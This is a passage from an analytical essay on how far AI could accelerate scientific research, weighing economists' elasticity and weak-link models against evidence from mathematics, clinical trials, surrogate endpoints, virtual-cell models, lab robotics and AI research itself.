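The closest thing to a broad estimate is Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 analysis of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports that the median field had an elasticity of about 0.5. Amdahl's law has the same elasticity, with shares of time as the weights. However, the 2019 estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they don't directly measure how well thinking can replace experiments. For AI research, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence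 Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks.

Benjamin Jones also suggests checking whether a field's progress exploded when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. He says that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. Similarly, DNA sequencing improved a billionfold while the output of new drugs stagnated. Both cases suggest an elasticity below 1, but each gain affected only a narrow set of tasks.

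The elasticity can also rise as researchers find ways to replace experiments with computation. AlphaFold 2 made computation a good substitute for many measurements of protein structure, but only because biologists had already built a large archive of measured structures. A similar change in medicine would need similar data, so the elasticity could stay low for years and then rise quickly.

### The weak-link argument

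The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", calls the scarcest inputs "weak links". His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he also notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

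*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this argument to the whole American economy. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, partly because most studies find that machines replace workers only imperfectly. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

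Software accounts for about 2% of the economy. By their calculations, if AI could do everything that software does now in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with the replaced workers idle, and by nearly 80% if they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people and machines already there.

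Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with AI automating the production of ideas as well as goods. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model is no longer realistic at that point, but the simulation shows how much growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

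They attribute most past productivity growth to using machines for more tasks. They estimate that at least 87% of American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year, even if existing machines had kept improving. This estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when.

Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research. He assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and that a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, research would progress at most 4 times as fast, and if it took over 90%, at most 225 times as fast. AI would have to take over about half of the researchers' tasks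 to produce a tenfold speed-up like the one Amodei predicts, no matter how intelligent it is.

The figure of 225 depends on microscopes, laboratory animals and buildings also becoming infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of that spending, his formula gives a limit of about 18. That would still be extraordinary, but it would require AI to do nine tenths of what researchers do now, including manual work.

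Critics of these models doubt that the weak links will stay weak. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks together. He also objects that they estimate their parameters from decades in which AI could do little, and that they leave out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Charles Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040 but expects at least 30%, thinking that automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this research, takes a middle position, citing a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if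 automation spreads fast enough.

For decades, drug companies have had a strong incentive to make trials cheaper, but the cost per patient has risen. Coey's point about incentives is still a good one, and the incentive may matter more once AI scientists can work on the problem. Those scientists would also need permission to change how trials work, and patients willing to enroll.

### Four fields compared

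A single elasticity for all of science would hide large differences between fields. The table compares four of them:

| Field | Cost of a test | Delay before the result | Available data | Dependence on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mostly computing | Often hours or days | Published proofs, plus new problems a computer can check | Strong, but each step can be quick |
| Protein structure | About $100,000 to measure one, very little to predict one | Months or years to measure, far less to predict | A large, clean public archive | Weak, since laboratories can measure many proteins at once |
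| Cell biology | From $15 to check a small ring of DNA to large sums for studies of tissue | Hours to months | Plentiful, but often from cells that differ from those in patients | Strong, since each round shapes the next |
| Clinical medicine | Up to $500,000 per patient | Hours for pain relief, years for survival | Scarce and scattered among companies | Strong, since small trials come before large ones |

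Benjamin Jones expects a superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive. He thinks the gain may be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 shows what can happen when answers are quick to check. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a revised version of the test. The rise took about 14 months, roughly as long as a single Alzheimer's trial needs to follow its patients.

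AI models have also solved problems that no human had solved. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 more problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

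Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave can focus sharply at one moment, but the conjecture says, roughly, that the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Human mathematicians proved it for waves in two dimensions in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and that OpenAI had the proof in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction.

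Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to check the proof itself. One paper in the October release is 199 pages long, while the formal statement of its theorem takes nine lines. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the solutions in that release came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

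Researchers can afford many failures when checking results is cheap. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, or about 9%, close to the success rate of drugs that enter human trials. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If every attempt had cost $1,000, all 4,000 would have cost $4 million, enough to put eight people through a drug trial at $500,000 per patient.

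Even in mathematics, which needs no lab experiments, speeding up one step can leave another as the bottleneck. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that a paper by OpenAI's model spends too long on routine setup and obscures the crucial idea, and that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. If the goal is for mathematicians to understand the results, the time they need to read them now limits progress.

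Medicine needs that kind of understanding less, as lithium shows, but its results are harder to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will be the last bottleneck in an automated economy, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that consists of human oversight will limit the rest. Computers can do most of the verification in mathematics, but no program can certify that a drug will help people.

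### From cells to patients

AI can speed up cell biology more than clinical medicine because many cell experiments take days and robots can run thousands at once. Better models can also make existing experiments more informative. Mahajan gives the example of Recursion, a drug company that used to stain cells with dyes before photographing them, which usually meant killing them first. Recursion found that its AI models did just as well with plain microscope images, so it can now watch living cells change over hours, days and weeks.

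But the most useful measurements may still be too expensive. Mahajan would most like a map of where each of roughly 20,000 human proteins sits within a tumour, based on several samples of the same tumour. He doubts anyone could produce such data on a useful scale today. An AI scientist could identify which measurements it needed, but someone would have to pay for them and collect the tissue. Researchers would then still have to show that findings about cells also held in patients.

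In clinical medicine, much of the data that could have helped AI no longer exists. Mahajan says trial teams often take a tissue sample, measure the one or two things they care about and discard it. When they keep samples, other companies may have to negotiate with a competitor for access. Some companies are trying to predict slow outcomes from early signs in patients' data, which could shorten trials, but Mahajan says it isn't obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

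Many of the remaining tasks also require someone to be physically present. Nurses draw blood, surgeons take biopsies, and doctors examine patients and watch for side effects. If such tasks make up more than about half of the human work in clinical research, even unlimited intelligence could not produce a tenfold speed-up in Benjamin Jones's model at an elasticity of 0.5.

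## Could AI scientists remove the experimental bottleneck?

The limits in Benjamin Jones's model hold only while the remaining tasks need people and take as long as they do now. Optimists think AI scientists could change both. They expect AI to invent better research tools, to design drugs so effective that short trials are enough, to predict the results of many experiments without running them, and to direct robots that run the rest.

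### Were the great discoveries waiting for talent?

Amodei bases his forecast of a tenfold speed-up on how biologists made their most important discoveries, such as CRISPR, DNA sequencing and new kinds of microscope. A tiny number of people made them, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill. He reasons that success would look more like random search if lengthy experiments had limited progress. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and many began as cheap side projects that few people believed in. Most did not depend on one another, so more researchers could have made them in parallel. He thinks scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more.

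Some scientists have a remarkable record. In 2005 Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden helped create optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. Deisseroth's laboratory later found a way to make brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's found a way to swell tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show finer detail. But talent is only part of the explanation, because early success also brings money, equipment and gifted students. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and two other economists found that biologists with long grants that tolerate early failure produced many more highly cited papers than equally accomplished colleagues on ordinary grants.

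CRISPR's 25-year delay is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but did not know their function. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and two other groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. In 2012 the laboratories of Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned one of that system's enzymes into a programmable cutter of DNA. So once biologists had a plausible function for the sequences, they took seven years to develop a gene-editing tool.

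An AI scientist might have shortened the 18 years before that. Mojica found the matches by comparing sequences with a public database, which is cognitive labour, and journals then rejected his paper for more than a year. But only 88 of the roughly 4,500 stretches of DNA he examined resembled anything in the database. Ten years earlier, when scientists had sequenced far fewer viruses, even a brilliant researcher might have found no matches.

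Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the leads that failed. Biologists in the 1990s knew of many other unexplained features of bacterial DNA, and nobody has counted how many led to nothing useful. A fair test would give an AI scientist only what was known in 1995 and count how many experiments it needed to develop a gene editor.

Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines suggests a different shortage, of funding rather than talent. Katalin Karikó worked on mRNA as a medicine throughout the 1990s, and her university demoted her when she failed to win grants. An AI scientist that judged proposals well could have helped her, but a million AI scientists writing their own proposals would have added to the competition for grants.

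The discoveries also depend on one another more than Amodei suggests. Markov Bio, a biotechnology start-up, calls DNA sequencing a "metatool" in a 2022 essay, because many newer instruments convert some other property of a cell into DNA and then read it. The discovery of CRISPR also depended on sequencing, because researchers needed a database of viral DNA to compare with the bacterial sequences.

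Sequencing also shows that treatments can lag far behind a great tool. Markov Bio recalls that in 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public effort to sequence the human genome, predicted that in 20 years doctors would match treatment to each tumour's "molecular fingerprint" and have gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. Sequencing kept getting cheaper, but most of the forecast did not come true. CRISPR did better. Regulators approved the first medicine based on it, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, 11 years after the tool appeared. If ten such tools arrived at once, patients might get ten such medicines, but they would probably still wait about a decade.

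Amodei is probably right that better thinking would have produced some tools years earlier, but his evidence does not show that it would have produced them ten times as fast.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei's argument about trials has solid mathematics behind it. If a trial compares survival in two equal groups and should have a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit, the number of deaths it needs is roughly

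deaths needed = 42 ÷ (ln of the hazard ratio)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. A drug that lowers the risk of death by 10% has a hazard ratio of 0.9 and needs about 3,800 deaths. At 0.7 the number is about 330, and at 0.4, the result for daraxonrasib in pancreatic cancer, it is only 50. A very effective drug therefore needs a much smaller or shorter trial.

His best example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months. Moderna's vaccine went through these steps:

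| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | The virus's genome is public |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna settles the vaccine's design |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July 2020 | Phase III begins, with about 30,000 people |
| 16 November 2020 | First results show about 94% protection |
| 18 December 2020 | The FDA authorises emergency use |
| 31 January 2022 | The FDA grants full approval |

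Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from first dose to emergency authorisation in nine months. Nobody had developed a vaccine so fast before the pandemic, which shows that trials can move much faster than they usually do. But designing the vaccine took only two of the 342 days from start to authorisation, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Greater intelligence could have made a larger difference earlier, during the decades of work on mRNA and the years of work on coronavirus proteins that made a two-day design possible.

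The conditions were also unusual. The American government paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies prepared each phase while the previous one was still running. The virus was spreading so fast that 196 people in the trial had fallen ill by the main analysis, 185 of them on placebo. A trial of a vaccine against a rare infection would have taken much longer to record that many cases.

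Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, but the FDA wanted about that long just for follow-up after the second dose, because a trial can show that a drug works without detecting its rare harms. If 15,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000. The vaccine's best-known serious side effect, inflammation of the heart, affected roughly one young man in 10,000, and doctors recognised it only in 2021, after millions of doses. In a pandemic, the benefit of speed easily outweighed that risk, but it might not for a drug that treats a mild, common condition.

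Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies to Amodei's suggestion in an interview that trials might take one year. She argues that even good drugs can need slow trials, as in osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Osteoporosis has a good laboratory model, which most diseases lack. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and results in these rats predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet companies stay away, and only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

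Her argument is weaker against drugs with very large effects. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year and a new drug prevents 60% of these fractures. A trial with 10,000 people would see about 70 fractures in its first year, more than the 50 it needs. Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial when the outcome happens at a steady rate, but not when the benefit comes late. A trial of a drug that stops Alzheimer's 15 years before symptoms would show almost no difference in its first year, even with a million participants.

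### Measuring something sooner

When outcomes take a long time to appear, researchers usually measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Some surrogates have worked very well. In the 1990s, researchers showed that the amount of HIV in the blood predicts who will develop AIDS, which let drug companies test new drug combinations in months.

The record in cancer is much poorer. In 2015, Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published estimates of how closely surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage or the time until a tumour grows, track survival across trials. About half of the correlations were below 0.7, meaning that the surrogate explained less than half of the variation in survival, and just under a quarter were strong. The same year, Chul Kim and Prasad reviewed 36 cancer approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown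 longer survival for five, had failed to show it for 18, and had reported nothing on the other 13. Accelerated approval usually relies on a surrogate. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues found that only 43% of cancer drugs granted it more than five years earlier had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

These figures probably make surrogates look somewhat worse than they are. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides any gain in survival. Still, a company that used AI to optimise tumour shrinkage would often be optimising a poor predictor of survival.

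A surrogate can also fail when a drug works in a new way. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered the "bad" kind by 25%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 died on torcetrapib and 59 died without it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Amodei expects AI to create new kinds of therapy, and old surrogates are least reliable for those.

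Reliable surrogates attract research. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers drew 112% more private investment than solid tumours. About half of approvals for solid tumours used short-term surrogates, compared with 92% for blood cancers. The study also estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7–23%.

American regulators have already made some of the changes that optimists want. In April 2025 the FDA announced plans to phase out compulsory animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, and to accept computer models and human tissue instead. That June it began offering vouchers for a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, and it later gave one to daraxonrasib. In December 2025 it accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures. In February 2026 its leaders said that one good trial plus supporting evidence,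 rather than the traditional two trials, would normally be enough for approval.

The FDA has also begun to adapt its rules to treatments made for a single patient. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a deadly metabolic disease using a gene editor that scientists had taken about six months to make for his mutation. FDA officials then proposed approving such treatments based on a plausible mechanism and results in a few patients. This comes close to what Amodei hopes for, but it suits diseases with one known genetic cause and treatments whose effect is obvious without a large comparative trial.

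The vouchers save at most 11 months of a 12-year process. Accepting bone density as a trial endpoint could save more, because it changes within two years and trials need far fewer people to detect the change. But researchers worked for 12 years to win that acceptance. Teslo blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, little funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a slow, opaque procedure at the FDA. An AI scientist could have done the statistics in an afternoon, but it would still have needed the companies' data.

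Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, as well as comparison groups built from past patients' records. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School, sensibly adds that developers should test such models against outcomes in real patients, not only against other models. Teslo puts more weight on small early trials, which teach researchers how a drug behaves in people. In Australia, most of these trials can start once an ethics committee agrees and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that patients there receive a first dose about twice as fast as in the United States.

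### Prediction without understanding

Markov Bio draws a different lesson from the history of medicine, arguing that biomedicine stagnated because researchers insisted on mechanisms that humans can understand. They broke cells into ever smaller parts and drew ever larger diagrams of how the parts interact, but these diagrams do not show how to make a patient well. Even a perfect diagram would not be enough, because simulating human tissue from its chemistry would need far too much computing, although scientists have done this for a whole bacterium with 493 genes.

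The essay proposes learning a different kind of model directly from data. The model would take the current state of a cell or patient and a possible treatment, and predict the state that follows. A computer could then search for a treatment that leads from sick to healthy, even if nobody could explain why it works. If this is right, AI scientists don't need to use the method whose history the critics cite.

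The idea comes from computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Chess programs with hand-written rules lost to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) writes that drugs found by brute-force data analysis are about to reach the market, though he names none.

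Lithium and chlorpromazine support part of this argument, since doctors used both long before anyone could explain how they worked. But AlphaZero could easily play millions of games, and language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas getting new data from cells requires experiments. Markov Bio accepts this, and names the capacity to experiment on living systems as the main bottleneck for the next few decades. Its third example, self-driving cars, also fits its argument imperfectly. It predicted that Waymo's approach, which relies on detailed maps and human categories, would lose to systems that learn everything from data, but by 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week.

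In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, claimed that large amounts of data had made scientific theories unnecessary. Codon's *AI for Science* reports that critics mocked him at once, and that 15 years later little of what he predicted had happened because biological data were not good enough.

### How good are virtual cells?

Researchers have begun to build what Markov Bio describes at the scale of one cell, using models called virtual cells that predict how a cell will respond to a disturbance. The data for these models come mostly from Perturb-seq experiments, in which scientists use CRISPR to turn a gene up or down and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell.

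Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them trained beforehand on huge collections of cells. In one test, scientists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models saw all the single results and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other pairs. The competition was a sum that a schoolchild could do:

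predicted activity for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

All seven models made larger errors than this sum. The sum cannot predict when disturbing two genes together will have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects added together, but the models were no better at finding these cases than a rule that always predicts no change. In another test, the models predicted the effects of disturbing single genes whose disturbance was not in their training data. None was consistently more accurate than predicting the average response to disturbing the other genes. Researchers at Pfizer reported a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025).

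Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, though they asked the models' inventors to check their code to keep the comparison fair. A simple linear model trained on experiments in a different type of cell outperformed everything else they tested. Training on millions of undisturbed cells added little, so models seem to learn much less from observations of cells than from experiments that alter them.

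Later results are better but mixed. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six complex prediction models with three simpler ones, and the complex models still did not consistently do better. The scores also depended heavily on what was measured. For blood donors who were not in the training data, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at above 0.9, but the predicted lists of the 50 genes that changed most scored only about 0.35 for overlap with the true list. For new chemical compounds, two of the better models predicted the direction of a change correctly 81% of the time, but underestimated its size by more than two-thirds. A drug developer needs to know which genes respond and how strongly. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, mentions newer comparisons in which deep models do better, but concludes that the question is open.

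The non-profit Arc Institute tracks the field with a yearly contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, which drew more than 1,200 teams when it first ran in 2025. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive guesses on every measure, and that the winners had combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. The next contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in six types of cell without seeing any results from those cells (*The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). This task is closer to medicine, where the cells that matter most are often impossible to grow or disturb in a laboratory.

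In the 2026 contest, a score of 0 meant doing no better than the average response, and 1 meant matching a repeat of the real experiment. The median on the public leaderboard was 0.071. *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (DeepTech, 2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399. The best models now clearly beat the average response, even in unfamiliar cells. But according to DeepTech's headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a vast collection of experimental data, so the winners still relied on running more experiments to do well.

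Unfamiliar cells are hard to predict because a model can fit its training data without learning the underlying mechanism. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* illustrates this with planets. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on tens of millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted where planets would go very accurately. When they then trained it to calculate the force of gravity, it produced nonsensical laws that differed between sets of solar systems. The model had learned rules of thumb that worked only for orbits like those it had seen. A drug that works in a new way also takes a patient outside the training data, where a correct mechanism is more useful than a good record of prediction.

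### Robots and miniature organs

If models need more experiments, robots might run them. Albergotti expects that within years, humanoid robots with skilful hands will work in laboratories day and night, handling mice and slicing tissue while AI models plan the next round of experiments. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 could do about four times as much. Running overnight would also shorten each project. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and part of that is waiting for someone to come back in the morning.

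AI scientists would still have to wait for cells to divide. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, points out that a human cell divides about once a day. Scientists can replace the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a species that divides in under ten, but they have no faster substitute for human tissue. Materials would also cost money. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to $0.10, and has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, or $300, so the DNA alone for testing a million designs of that size would cost $300 million.

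Jacob Kimmel, the head of NewLimit, doubts that robots are close to replacing people. A factory robot repeats one sequence of movements, but a biologist makes many small decisions based on faint signals. Kimmel told Transformer that nobody can yet reproduce anything like the human hand. Transformer gives the examples of holding a wriggling mouse pup and feeling the resistance of a badly placed electrode, and expects robots to need years, if not decades, to acquire such skills. Codon reports that companies offering robotic laboratories over the internet struggled to attract academics, partly because messy methods are hard to turn into exact code.

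Noticing the unexpected may be harder to automate than dexterity. Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, which built the AI scientist Robin, described a project that failed for six months before his team found that a chemical seeping from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. To catch that, he wrote, a robot would have to pick up the dish and see an oily film that should not be there. Robots with better cameras and models could learn to do this. The robots that carried out GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo show how much can be automated when the method is simple enough. Work with animals and patients' tissue is the most informative but also the least simple.

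Organoids, small pieces of tissue that scientists grow from stem cells or from a patient's tumour, could provide some of that information in the dish. In 2018 Georgios Vlachogiannis and colleagues grew organoids from patients with advanced cancers of the digestive system. When a drug failed in the organoid, it always failed in the patient, and when it worked in the organoid, it worked in the patient 88% of the time, though the study made only about 20 comparisons. A year later, a Dutch team found that organoids predicted the response to one chemotherapy for bowel cancer in more than 80% of patients but could not predict the response to another. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on chips lined with human liver cells. The chips detected 87% of the drugs that had damaged patients' livers despite passing animal tests, and did not flag any safe drug as toxic.

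These are real improvements in predictive validity, and an AI scientist could run thousands of organoids at once. But organoids usually have no blood supply, immune system or other organs, and they are immature. Brain organoids resemble a fetal brain, so they are a doubtful model of a disease that begins at age 70.

Ageing is the extreme case. Kimmel says there is no practical way to collect many measurements of how long a primate lives. In the late 1980s, two American teams began feeding rhesus monkeys less to see whether they would live longer. One team found a benefit and the other did not, and in 2017 they were still working out why. Amodei agrees that research on ageing most needs an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan. But proving that such a sign is reliable still requires waiting to learn how long the animals or people live.

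### Training on the trials AI should shorten

The same circular problem arises wherever AI is supposed to shorten trials. A model that predicts patients' outcomes from early signs has to be trained on finished trials, which ran at the old speed. Teslo makes the same point about drug design. Most AI systems for it are trained on data from cells and animals, so they inherit the flaws of cells and animals as substitutes for human patients, and only human data can correct those flaws.

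Progress is still possible despite this circle. Thousands of trials have already finished, and researchers used dozens of them to validate bone density as a surrogate endpoint. Investigators can also make each new trial more useful for training models by collecting more samples. But old trials are most informative about old kinds of drug, as torcetrapib showed, so the first drugs of a new kind will still need long trials. Better models would mainly speed up the second and later rounds.

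In a small demonstration, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents worked on the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge for 34 days at a cost of about $7,700. The organisers allowed only two official scores a day, so the agents built their own test and ran 4,550 experiments against it. Scores on the first version of that test had a correlation of just 0.24 with the official score. The agents repaired the test whenever the two scores disagreed, and the correlation reached 0.88. The largest single improvement came after a person noticed that one of the six official measures had been stuck at zero. On the final test, the agents' model scored 0.22 and came 102nd out of 807.

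AI agents can build a good substitute for a scarce measurement if they get enough real results to correct it. Wang and colleagues got 47 real results in about a month, while drug developers can wait years for a single result.

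## Does the biomedical record apply to AI that does AI research?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used the record of neuroscience and cancer research to argue that AI would advance slowly. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and to set off a "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, by 2045. In their essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they proposed that a "complexity brake" slows science, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn anything further.

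According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. Engineers could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that neuroscientists were nowhere near a detailed understanding, and that copying a brain would require much of the same knowledge. They also thought AI research was advancing too slowly to succeed without help from neuroscience. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they wrote that nobody could create the software for a singularity without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

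Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than the finished brain. He calculated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that only about half of that concerns the brain, which has trillions of connections. The rest of the detail has to come from repetition and learning. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem on which better algorithms alone had brought a 43,000-fold gain in 15 years.

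Allen and Greaves were largely right about neuroscience. Fifteen years later, neuroscientists still cannot reliably predict the activity of a worm's 302 neurons from its wiring diagram. AI advanced anyway, because engineers built it from scratch. They write a fairly short program that specifies how artificial neurons connect and how to adjust the connections after each wrong guess. Training on huge amounts of text then sets billions of connection strengths that nobody chose. This fits Kurzweil's point about simple designs, though he too expected engineers to learn more from the brain than they did.

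The premise that AI depends on neuroscience failed. Slow progress in brain research is therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI research, unless AI research has slow steps of its own.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the biomedical record does apply. In 2025 he revived the complexity brake in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* to dispute AI 2027, a forecast in which AI makes AI research a hundred times as fast within a few years. He argued that AI research is messy because researchers make progress by exploring data, building intuitions and taking risks on large training runs, while AI models are best at improving a narrow score by trial and error. A reader replied that AI 2027 assumes AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. If so, messiness may delay such an AI but would not slow it down much once it existed. The reply seems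 right, but it leaves open how much waiting for experiments would slow even an excellent researcher.

### Experiments on brains and on networks

Nobody designed a brain or a large neural network part by part. Evolution shaped one and training shapes the other, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the parts do. But neural networks are far easier to experiment on:

| | Living tissue and patients | Artificial neural networks |
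|---|---|---|
| Copying | No two patients or tumours are the same | Exact copies, as many as the chips can run |
| Recording | A small sample of cells, which the measurement often kills | Every value at every step |
| Altering | A few genes or cells at a time, often with side effects | Any connection, and researchers can undo the change |
| Length of a test | Days in cells, years in patients | Minutes to months |
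| Permission | Ethics committees, regulators and the patients themselves | Usually only the company's own |

AI researchers can copy a network, which makes it much easier to establish cause and effect. Patients differ, so a trial often needs hundreds of them to separate a drug's effect from chance. An AI researcher can change one connection in one of two identical networks, give both the same input, and know that any difference in their calculations comes from that change.

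Feedback is also faster in AI research than in biology. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI agents can try a change to an AI system, observe the result and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. They say advances in biology may depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive.

However, AI researchers use small networks much as biomedical researchers use laboratory mice. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so developers cannot test every idea at full size. They try most ideas on small networks and hope that the results carry over. For some measurements the results carry over extremely well, far better than any animal test predicts the outcome of a drug trial. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from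 training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

A new method's value is harder to predict than the loss of a larger version of an existing model. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of computing but relatively small ones when they use little. A laboratory that tested only small transformers could have underestimated the design, much as a drug company can abandon a compound that does little in mice but would have helped people.

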